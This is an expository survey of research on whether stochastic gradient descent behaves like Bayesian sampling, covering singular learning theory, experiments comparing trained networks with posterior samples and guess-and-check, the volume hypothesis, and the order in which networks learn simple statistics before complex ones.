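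Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, measured the noise in deep networks and found that it was confined to about 1% of the dimensions. They proved that when the noise differs across dimensions, the most likely weights are not in general at the minima of the loss, and that SGD can circulate in loops instead of settling. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, derived a long-run distribution that resembles exp(−C/T), but with C replaced by an energy that depends on both the loss and the noise. The weights with the lowest energy therefore may not have the lowest loss.

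SGD's noise can also disappear. At a perfect fit, every batch gradient is zero, so SGD stops moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks that only multiply matrices. Under simplifying assumptions about the weights, the long-run distribution of each learned feature collapsed to a single point when the training answers were exact. When the answers contained random errors, which keep the gradients fluctuating, the distribution was close to exp(−C/T). The noise also had little effect on the order in which the networks learned features, so in this setting the tendency to learn the strongest features first comes from the gradient and not from sampling.

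The equation also assumes very small steps. For a single weight and a loss with curvature a, steps of size η make the variance too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/2). The variance is 5% too large at ηa = 0.1 and twice the correct value at ηa = 1, and the weight has no stationary distribution once ηa reaches 2. Practitioners usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the steps more accurate. But it also lowers the temperature towards zero, which leaves the weights in whichever region they occupy.

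The hardest condition to meet is that training must run long enough to explore the loss landscape. The previous section had a loss with minima at −1 and +1, separated by a barrier of height ¼. With Langevin noise at T = 0.05 and steps of size 0.1, a standard approximation puts the average time to cross the barrier at about 6,600 steps. At T = 0.01, it is about three trillion. The time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) reports a similar result for SGD, which eventually gets close to the lowest loss but may take exponentially long to get there. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved a simplified network exactly and found cases of *broken ergodicity*, in which a run cannot reach every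 region however long it lasts.

### Singular learning theory

Even an ideal sampler would behave differently in a neural network than in the bowl-shaped examples, because many weight settings compute the same function. For instance, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes how a Bayesian posterior behaves in models with this redundancy.

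Suppose a network has two weights and outputs a²b times its input x, because the weight a acts in two successive layers. If both weights are uniformly random between −1 and 1, a²b has a 19% chance of being within 0.01 of zero and a 0.41% chance of being within 0.01 of 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the chances are 2% and 0.004%. As the data specify the function more precisely, the zero function therefore goes from 46 times as likely as the other function to about 480 times as likely. It is favored because the output is zero whenever either weight is zero, regardless of the other weight's value.

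The *learning coefficient* λ measures this effect. Near a best-fitting setting, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. In a model without redundancy, λ is half the number of weights. Redundancy makes λ smaller, so the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. In the example with a squared-error loss, λ is ¼ for the zero function and ½ for the function 0.5x.

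For n examples, the negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight is approximately

n × (average loss) + λ log n

Among regions that fit equally well, the posterior concentrates where λ is smallest, which is where redundancy is greatest. A region with a larger λ needs a better fit to compensate. For example, a region whose λ is larger by 5 and whose average loss is lower by 0.01 overtakes the more redundant region in posterior probability at about 4,200 examples. The switch between the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias is of the same kind.

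*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes "simpler" in this theory as having a smaller λ, not fewer parameters, and notes that the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. λ also differs from description length because it depends on how the weights represent a function.

The Bayesian calculation can nevertheless predict what ordinary training does. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) calculated the posterior for a small network that had to copy the previous item in a sequence using attention, a component of language models. The calculation predicted that the network would switch abruptly from averaging over the whole sequence to copying at around 300 training sequences. The paper reports observing the switch both with Bayesian sampling and when training with Adam.

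Knowing which region has more posterior probability doesn't tell us when training will move from one region to another. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later starts to answer new cases correctly. The paper associates the later solution with a smaller λ. But the number of examples stays fixed throughout training, so the formula above can't predict when the transition happens, which depends on the optimizer.

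### A posterior limited by access

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, combine singular learning theory with a model of how SGD moves. They compare the weights late in training to a particle seeping through porous rock, slowed by narrow passages and dead ends. In ordinary random motion, distance grows as the square root of time. In their model, it grows as a smaller power of time, with an exponent that depends on λ and on how quickly SGD spreads through the region open to it.

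The model has a local stationary distribution proportional to exp(−γL/D), where L is the average loss, γ is a constant and D measures how freely the weights move in a given region. This is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on how accessible the region is. Because SGD cannot easily reach some regions, it can concentrate more heavily in others than the true posterior does.

To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks from different random initial weights to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the solutions with its share of an approximate posterior from Langevin sampling. SGD's solutions were more concentrated in one cluster than the posterior was. After the correction for accessibility, the two distributions were nearly identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence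 of 0.009 (0 means no difference).

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction contains an adjustable length scale that they chose by comparing the predicted distribution with SGD's solutions. They also started the posterior sampler from solutions that SGD had found, so the test could easily miss regions of high posterior probability that SGD never reached.

They also measured how far the weights of larger networks moved. For three small language models, the distance grew as training time to the power of 0.32 to 0.49. For three image classifiers, fine-tuned at a very low learning rate, the power was 0.004 or less. At a power of 0.004, doubling the training time increases the distance by only 0.3%, so training was hardly exploring new weights. The theory assumes that an approximate resting distribution exists, and it does not fully cover Adam.

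### Moving among perfect fits

Networks that fit their training data perfectly usually have a large connected set of weights with zero loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how weights move within such a set under the Langevin equation when the noise is weak compared with the gradient.

The a²b network shows the mechanism. If the correct output is always zero, every point on the lines a = 0 and b = 0 fits perfectly. Suppose the weights start on the line b = 0. Noise keeps pushing b slightly away from zero, and the gradient pushes it back. The strip of nearly perfect weights around this line gets wider as a approaches zero, because b affects the output less when a is small. Random motion therefore tends to carry the weights towards the wide end. Larsson calculates that this pull is proportional to 1/a, so it grows without limit as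 a shrinks. Once the weights reach the line a = 0, where λ is smaller, they stay on it.

In general, Larsson's candidate process moves through regions with ever smaller λ until it reaches the most redundant one accessible from its starting point. So noise alone can produce a bias towards redundant solutions after the loss has stopped falling. Larsson has not proved that the full Langevin process converges to this candidate, and the results require equal noise in all directions and a very smooth loss, which excludes many common networks. The noise in ordinary SGD also vanishes when the network fits the training data perfectly, so the mechanism needs another source, such as deliberately added noise.

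### The prior that training would imply

If training did reach its resting distribution, its prior would come from the penalty in C rather than from the distribution of the random initial weights, because a resting distribution does not depend on where the process started. The usual penalty on large weights would give the bell-shaped prior mentioned earlier. Without any penalty, the prior is flat over all weight values, and the weights may drift outwards without ever reaching a resting distribution.

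The prior over functions from random initial weights is therefore the right prior for guess and check, but not necessarily for long training. Das and colleagues found that the size of the initial weights strongly affected accuracy under SGD with a low learning rate, so those runs cannot have reached a common stationary distribution.

A penalty on large weights can, in principle, produce a very strong simplicity bias. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for a certain type of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function f satisfy

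smallest sum of |θᵢ/δ|ᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, δ is the spacing between the values a weight can take, and p is at least 1. With p = 2, the sum is proportional to the usual penalty, the sum of squared weights. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the formula held exactly for a function with a complexity of a million bits, that function would need about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest possible size.

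The proof translates between networks and programs in both directions. A program can describe a network with k non-zero weights by listing them, which takes about k log₂ k bits for their positions and comparatively few for their values. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of non-zero entries in a large, mostly empty matrix, and use a small additional circuit to read and run it. The best possible network under a suitably calibrated penalty therefore compresses its training data asymptotically as well as the best hypothesis under a prior of 2^(−K(f)), which halves a function's probability for each additional bit of description.

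The theorem requires networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, have unlimited working memory and store each weight with fixed precision. It concerns only the global optimum, and Musat does not analyse whether training finds it. No algorithm could find this optimum for every function, since that would give uncomputable information about Kolmogorov complexity.

A sampler would not necessarily share this bias. With a bell-shaped prior on the weights, a function's probability depends on the total volume of weight settings that compute it, not only on the smallest one. Musat found that as networks with independent random weights grow wider, either small weight norms become vanishingly rare or almost all the networks never produce any output. The theorem therefore concerns minimising the norm and does not show that SGD samples from a prior that favours short programs.

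### Why full exploration would erase order

Early batches influence later training only through the weights and optimizer state they leave behind, which are the starting point for the rest of training. If training then continued on random batches until it reached a unique resting distribution, the order of the early batches could not affect the probabilities of the final weights. Hennick and De Baerdemacker make the related point that their model's resting distribution does not depend on the early stage of training.

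Lasting order effects are therefore evidence that training has not reached its resting distribution. Suppose two groups of runs see the same data in different orders and then train in the same way on shuffled batches. If the groups still compute different functions on average, the shuffled training has not explored enough to erase the effect of the order. This holds even when unequal noise makes the resting distribution differ from the posterior. In the loss with two minima, Langevin noise at T = 0.05 would erase the effect of the first two batches within tens of thousands of steps, while at T = 0.01 the effect would outlast any practical training run.

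Testing for an order effect requires comparing groups of runs, because a single draw from a resting distribution still depends on recent batches. For the averaging learner with a learning rate of 0.002, the last 1,000 draws make up 86% of the final estimate. Different weights alone don't establish an order effect, since two runs may end with different weights that compute the same function. The absence of an order effect doesn't establish posterior sampling either, because gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss reaches the same minimum in any order without sampling.

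When training happens in successive stages, however, the resting distribution depends only on the current loss. Suppose the second stage's loss includes neither the first stage's data nor a penalty that represents them. A run that fully explored this loss would then retain nothing from the earlier data. A Bayesian would keep that information, but SGD keeps it only because it doesn't move far enough to lose it.

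## Experiments that count which functions trained networks find

Researchers can train the same network many times on the same data, count how often it learns each function, and compare those frequencies with Bayesian probabilities. They count functions rather than weights because two runs almost never end at the same weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale for standard architectures in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020).

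### Turning a network into a list of labels

The experiments reduced each task to a yes-or-no question. In the main experiment, networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As soon as a network classified every training image correctly, training stopped and the network labelled 100 new images. That list of 100 labels counted as the network's function, so two networks with the same list had the same function, even if they would have labelled other images differently.

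With two possible labels for each of 100 test examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists of predictions. A network this large can in principle produce any of them while fitting its training data. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks per experiment, each from new random weights, and recorded how often each list appeared. They needed a small test set because these counts are useful only if the same lists appear repeatedly. Doubling the size of the test set would roughly square the number of networks required.

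The Bayesian side of the comparison starts from the prior over functions. The likelihood is 1 for a function that gets every training label right and 0 for any other, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that fit and rescaled to add up to one. *Guess and check*, which draws random weights until a network fits the data, would sample from this posterior exactly, but it would take far too long with 10,000 training images.

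They used a *Gaussian process* instead. As a network's layers get wider, the outputs of random networks on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and a program can calculate its correlations from the network's design. If the labels are treated as targets of +1 and −1 with a squared-error loss, Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior that is easy to sample from. This posterior only approximates that of a real network, whose layers have finite width.

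### How closely the counts matched

For the digits, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the posterior samples mislabelled 1.61%. The two sets shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior's probability. The two frequencies of a shared function were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total under either method.

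Most of the 10³⁰ lists have about half the labels wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer. SGD and the posterior therefore both concentrate on the same tiny fraction of the lists.

However, the match is a less demanding test than these numbers suggest. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list is close to the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. Two methods with the same error rate on each image will therefore give entire lists nearly the same probabilities. If only five of the 100 images were doubtful, there would be just 32 plausible lists. The result still shows that uncertainty about each image was similar under SGD and the posterior, which the procedure did not guarantee.

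The correlation also appeared with other data and network designs, including convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, trained on pictures of clothing; a network that reads text in sequence, trained on film reviews; and a small network trained on measurements of the ionosphere. Most of these experiments used the more common cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With this loss, the posterior has no exact formula even for a Gaussian process, so the experiments needed a second approximation. The correlations remained strong, but the frequencies under SGD and the posterior differed more, and the experiments can't separate approximation error from a real difference between the two.

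*Max-pooling* keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. Adding it to a convolutional network made the most accurate of the common functions appear more often among the trained networks and raised its probability under the posterior. In this case, the architecture improved accuracy at least partly by changing the prior.

Similar average errors don't guarantee similar functions. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the *neural tangent kernel*, a model of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior. Yet about a third of the SGD runs found functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel. This limits what can be concluded from the later experiments on guess and check, which compare only accuracies.

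### Where training departs from the posterior

The posterior does not depend on batch size or optimizer, so any effect of these choices must come from training. On the digits, the optimizers Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. With Adam and the cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and made the frequencies of the most common functions very similar to those for batches of 128. With the squared-error loss, by contrast, larger batches gave better accuracy.

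Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. They are small next to the 50% error of a typical function that fits the training data, so the prior better explains why these networks generalize at all. But the error rate more than doubles with batch size, which is a large effect for anyone who wants an accurate classifier, and the posterior does not predict this change.

The agreement also depended on the data. When 20% of the training labels were random, the trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the posterior samples. The functions that both methods found held 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at them. The other runs ended at functions to which the posterior gives very little weight. With correct labels, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images strengthened the correlation.

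Mingard and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing two regions of weight space. The first contains all the weights that compute a given function, and its size determines the function's posterior probability. The second contains all the starting weights from which training leads to that function. If the first region is 10¹⁰ times larger for function A than for function B, training can distort the odds by a factor of 100 and still find A 10⁸ times as often as B. If it is only 10 times larger, the same distortion can make B more frequent. Random labels flatten the posterior, so the details of training matter more.

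This argument is informal, but it doesn't require SGD to reach a stationary distribution. Most runs stopped at the first perfect fit, so SGD had little chance to reach one. In one experiment, training with Adagrad continued for 64 epochs after the first perfect fit, and the correlation remained strong.

### A prior that halves with every bit

These comparisons don't change the prior, so they can't show that its simplicity bias makes the networks accurate. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by weakening the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of their 2023 study of the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven binary variables. A network learned the answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs and had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance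 on the 64 unseen inputs.

With a standard spread of initial weights, the total prior probability is nearly the same at every level of complexity, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ while the prior probability of each one falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number grows this way because K bits can encode 2ᴷ different descriptions.

An idealised calculation shows why it matters how fast the prior falls with complexity. Suppose there are 2ᴷ functions with a complexity of K bits, for each whole number K from 0 to 128, and the correct function has a complexity of 30 bits. If each function's prior probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the correct function has a prior probability of about 2⁻³⁷. A function unrelated to the correct one fits 64 answers by chance with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, so all such functions together have a weight of at most about 2⁻⁶⁴. The correct function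 has more than a hundred million times that weight.

A very strong preference for simplicity can still be too weak to help. If the prior falls half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one, but there are so many complex functions that together they hold almost all the probability. The correct function's prior drops to about 2⁻⁸¹, and the complex functions that fit the data by chance outweigh it by about 100,000 to one.

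Mingard and colleagues similarly weakened the simplicity bias in real networks. They increased the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 in ten-layer networks with *tanh* units, whose outputs level off for large inputs. At the larger scale, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so random networks compute more erratic functions. They estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so even the simplest functions each had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and random weights almost always gave complex functions.

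They then trained both kinds of network from 1,000 random starting points until each fitted its 64 examples. On simple targets, the larger-scale networks made many more errors. They typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the function that the standard-scale networks learned most often was typically simpler. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets. No prior could avoid this, because averaged over all possible targets, every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs.

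Changing the spread of the initial weights also changes how gradient descent proceeds, as Das and colleagues showed with image classifiers, so the loss of accuracy could have come from training rather than the prior. A Bayesian prediction helps separate the two. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the total prior at each level of complexity. The product predicted how complex the learned functions would be without using any information about training.

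The prediction matched the main trends for both weight scales, three targets and several training set sizes. This is good evidence that the prior caused most of the difference. The test is coarse, though, because it groups functions by complexity and represents each level by only the five functions closest to the target.

Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 digits or 5,000 small colour photographs also generalized worse with larger initial weights. The same prediction isn't feasible for these datasets because there are too many possible functions, so changes in training could still explain the result. Mingard and colleagues could not make the simplicity bias much stronger than the standard one, so it is unknown whether a stronger bias would help or hurt.

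### Guess and check against gradient descent

If the prior mostly explains why networks generalize, they should also generalize without gradient descent. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues developed this idea into the *volume hypothesis*, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy a much larger volume than those that don't. They reported that guess and check was about as accurate as SGD at similar normalised losses.

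Guess and check is exact and doesn't rely on a Gaussian process or infinite width, but it needs too many guesses to be practical beyond tiny problems. If each guess had an even chance of getting each yes-or-no label right, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 guesses on average, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced the earlier result to the initial weights. They used SGD and guess and check to collect 2,000 small convolutional networks each that perfectly separated 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When each weight started at a random value between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initial weights, scaled to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of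 guess and check hardly changed.

The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess and check, which uses only the network's classifications. These networks are built from *ReLU* units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number therefore multiplies the outputs by the same number and doesn't change any classification. In SGD, large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the classifications are right, the gradients almost vanish and the weights stop changing. This leaves the boundary between the classes close to some of the training images. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from them.

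Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. These networks fitted the data perfectly, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The solutions that SGD tends to reach must therefore be unusual among those that fit 16 images, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for this task.

Their experiments with larger networks separated the effects of width and depth. Widening the layers improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed the accuracy of guess and check or the probability that a random guess would fit the data. The benefit of width therefore came from gradient descent. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check, made random guesses less likely to fit, and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, and they don't claim that it holds for large training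 sets, on which deep networks often do well.

The results of Mingard and colleagues conflict with those of Peleg and Hein less directly than they appear to. Mingard and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 digit images instead of 16, and they computed the posterior with the infinite-width approximation, which Peleg and Hein consider inapplicable to practical networks. Their squared-error posterior also favours networks whose outputs are close to +1 or −1 on the training images, whereas guess and check accepts any network whose outputs have the right sign, even if they are only just on the correct side of zero. Some of what SGD adds in Peleg and Hein's experiments may therefore already be part of the posterior in the digit experiments.

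### Theorems on width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer to the title's question can depend on the network's shape. They studied a problem simple enough to analyze exactly, in which a learner has to reconstruct a hidden matrix (a table of numbers) from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The hidden matrix has *low rank*, meaning its rows are combinations of only a few patterns. The learner represents its guess as a product of several weight matrices, which act as the network's layers.

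Their theorem on width covers linear layers and certain others, including tanh but not ReLU. As the layers get wider, guess and check becomes no better at predicting new measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data. This happens because the entries of the product come to behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the available measurements gives no information about the others. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from very small initial weights does recover the hidden matrix when there are two linear layers. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, the two theorems together give the first proven case of guess and check doing worse than gradient descent.

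By contrast, the theorem on depth shows that adding layers can help guess and check generalize. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, most random guesses already have the right structure. The probability that guess and check fits the measurements but generalizes badly then falls at least as fast as one over the number of layers.

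Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends in experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements. The theorem on depth assumes a target with exactly the structure that deep products favour. Digits and photographs may not match the prior of a deep image classifier in the same way, so the theorem does not necessarily contradict Peleg and Hein's finding that extra layers hurt guess and check.

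Wide random networks generalize in the digit experiments because they tend to give similar outputs for similar images, so the training labels carry information about the test images. In the matrix problem, the test measurements don't overlap with the training measurements and are connected to them only by the low rank of the hidden matrix. A very wide random product is not biased toward low rank. The theorem therefore proves that gradient descent is necessary in some cases, but not how often such cases arise in practice.

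### The size of the training set

Pakman and colleagues observed that the evidence against the volume hypothesis came from very small training sets. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used much larger ones and mostly supported the hypothesis. Pakman's group tested sizes in between with networks that sorted images into ten classes. Every weight was either +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of networks was the number of weight settings in it.

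Counting those weight settings directly is impossible for networks with at least 75,000 weights, so the researchers used the *Wang–Landau algorithm* from statistical physics. The algorithm moves randomly through the settings, and each time it reaches a combination of training and test accuracy, it adds a penalty that makes a return to that combination less likely. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties give the relative number of settings for each one. Some runs took more than three weeks.

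The table gives the basic network's test accuracies on handwritten digits. The random sampling column gives the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly.

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Gradient descent on the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

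As the training set grew, SGD's advantage over random sampling shrank from 27.4 percentage points to 11.7 and then 6.7, and the settings that fit the training data perfectly clustered more tightly around a single test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the typical solution becomes nearly as good as the trained one when data are plentiful.

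The evidence for a steady decline is weaker than it looks in the table. Across three network designs and two sets of images, every gap shrank between 30 and 300 training images, but three of the six gaps for SGD grew by about one percentage point or less between 300 and 600. The trend also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. With 30 images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on the whole training set, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The gap in percentage points fell partly because both methods made fewer errors with more images.

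Gradient-based training was also more accurate than random sampling in every comparison, so these experiments don't show that it stops mattering at any size tested. The proposed resolution is consistent with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images, but confirming it would require similar measurements on larger training sets and on networks with ordinary weights.

### The chance of drawing a language model at random

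Guess and check is infeasible for language models, but researchers can estimate how unlikely it would be to succeed. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, made this estimate for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They started from the trained weights and measured how far they could move in random directions before the model's predictions changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate the size of the surrounding region of nearly equivalent models, and then the probability that random initial weights would fall inside it.

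The estimated probability was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, more than it would take to store every weight as a 32-bit number. The true probability is probably higher, because in so many dimensions, a few directions in which the region extends very far can account for most of its volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flat directions more often, but they say it is unclear how accurate their estimates are.

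Such a tiny number is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, because it is the probability of drawing one particular model or its near neighbours, not of drawing some model that predicts text equally well. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses likewise has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, although some sequence must occur. The hypothesis is that models that generalize well occupy more space than models that fit the training data equally well but generalize badly.

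Scherlis and Belrose tested this on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one version normally and another with an added penalty that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the second generalized worse, and by the end of training it occupied a smaller volume. This agrees with the hypothesis, though it compares only two kinds of network, and the penalty deliberately pushed one of them towards bad solutions. Scherlis and Belrose think that training probably does not sample from the exact posterior. They find it more plausible that training reaches each broad low-loss region with probability proportional to its prior volume, but does not sample correctly inside the region.

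A direct test would instead measure the volume of *initial* weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this as future work. The digit experiments estimated this volume by training up to a million networks and counting how many learned each behaviour.

### Order effects inside an average

The counts in the digit experiments pool runs that differ in both initial weights and batch order. The pooled counts could therefore match a posterior even if batch order had a strong effect on every run.

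Suppose that two functions, f and g, fit the training data and that the posterior gives each a probability of one half. Suppose also that half of all shuffles always lead to f and the other half always lead to g. An experimenter who trains a million networks with random shuffles will find f in about half of them and g in the rest, which matches the posterior even though the order of the data completely determined the result of each run. Averaging over random initial weights could hide their effect in the same way.

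Such an order effect would show up only in a comparison between groups of runs with different fixed orders. Mingard and colleagues reported only pooled frequencies, and the studies of guess and check used average accuracies, which contain even less information. The pooled frequencies also cover only shuffled data. A million random shuffles of 10,000 digits will practically never include one that presents all the even digits before the odd ones, so the counts don't show where training in that order would end.

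## Experiments on which features networks learn first and which they ignore

The counts in the digit experiments cover only the functions that networks compute at the end of training. Other experiments track a network during training, or train it on data in which several features each predict the label and then test which ones it uses. A *feature* here is any property of the input that carries information about the label, such as an animal's colour or shape.

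### Linear classifiers and what they explain

Two classifiers can each be right on 80% of images but make their mistakes on different ones, so showing that a linear classifier accounts for a network's early progress requires measuring how much their successes overlap. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how many bits of information the network's answer gives about the true label, and how many it still gives once the linear classifier's answer is known. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains. The linear classifier explains all of that success if both are right on the same 80% of images, and about a third of it if their errors are independent.

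They applied this measure to three image tasks and one artificial task. When each network became as accurate as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 74% to 80% of the network's success. Random control classifiers that were just as informative about the label explained 2% to 52%. The gap was narrowest for handwritten digits, at 79% against 52%. The share that the linear classifier explained stayed roughly constant as training continued until the networks fitted every training example.

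The result concerns agreement on the data, so the network's boundary between the classes can still be far from straight. In one small example, a straight line predicted the network's answers well after a few hundred steps, but the boundary was already very irregular away from the training points.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared an 18-layer network with smaller ones of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network accounted for the large one's progress up to a point but not for its later gains, and the shallowest reached that point first. The stages were less distinct for the four-layer and six-layer networks. The number of layers may be a poor measure of complexity, and Nakkiran and colleagues leave open which measure is right.

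### Averages before shapes

A second line of work concerns which statistics of the data a network uses. In images, the average value of each pixel is a first-order statistic, and the way two pixels vary together is a second-order one. Patterns that involve three or more pixels at once are higher-order. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks learn to use lower-order statistics before higher-order ones, a tendency they call *distributional simplicity bias*.

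Researchers built three imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The crudest reproduced only the averages and pairwise statistics of each class, while image-generating networks produced two more realistic versions. The researchers then trained copies of a classifier, with identical initial weights, on the real photographs and on each imitation, and tested all of them on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the classifier trained on the crudest imitation did as well as the one trained on real photographs. The classifiers trained on the more realistic imitations did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. With batches of 128 images, 50 steps is about an eighth of an epoch and 2,000 steps is about five epochs.

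Refinetti and colleagues saw the same pattern when they applied a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, to images. They also saw it in a network already trained on another image collection, so the pattern doesn't depend on starting from small, unrelated random weights.

A network can learn to use richer statistics of its data without computing a more complex function. Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron, whose boundary is a straight line throughout training. At first, the line's position depends on the difference between the averages of the two classes. The line then tilts to account for how the inputs vary together, and higher-order statistics finally bring it close to the best position.

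*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reverses this design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. The researchers edited photographs of one class so that their averages and pairwise statistics matched those of another, changing as little else as possible. A person would still recognise the original object in many of them. Early in training, networks often assigned the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched. One type of network did so for more than 40% of images after about 1,000 steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. The effect later faded, often to below chance.

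This fading is compatible with the finding that networks retain what the linear classifier got right, because simple statistics and shapes usually indicate the same class in real photographs. A network can keep classifying the same images correctly while it shifts from one kind of evidence to the other, and only edited images separate the two.

The paper also suggests why networks learn low-order statistics first. The expected loss can be written as a series with one group of terms for each order of statistics, and the terms of order n have a coefficient of 1/n!, which falls from 1/2 at second order to 1/24 at fourth. The low-order terms should therefore dominate the loss and its gradient at the start of training. This is a plausibility argument, because it assumes that the other factors in each term are well behaved.

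### Words, pairs of words and longer patterns

For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of neighbouring tokens and longer combinations. The same paper tested the Pythia language models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on random text with only realistic token frequencies and on random text that also had realistic pair frequencies. The models reached their lowest early loss on the first kind of text before the second, in both cases after about 64 to 256 training steps. The loss then rose until about 1,000 steps, as the models' predictions came to rely on structure that the random text lacked. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves.

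In most of the models, the loss later fell again. By then, the largest model's predictions improved over the course of each random sequence, which suggests that it was inferring the token frequencies from the sequence itself. If so, this second fall came from in-context updating.

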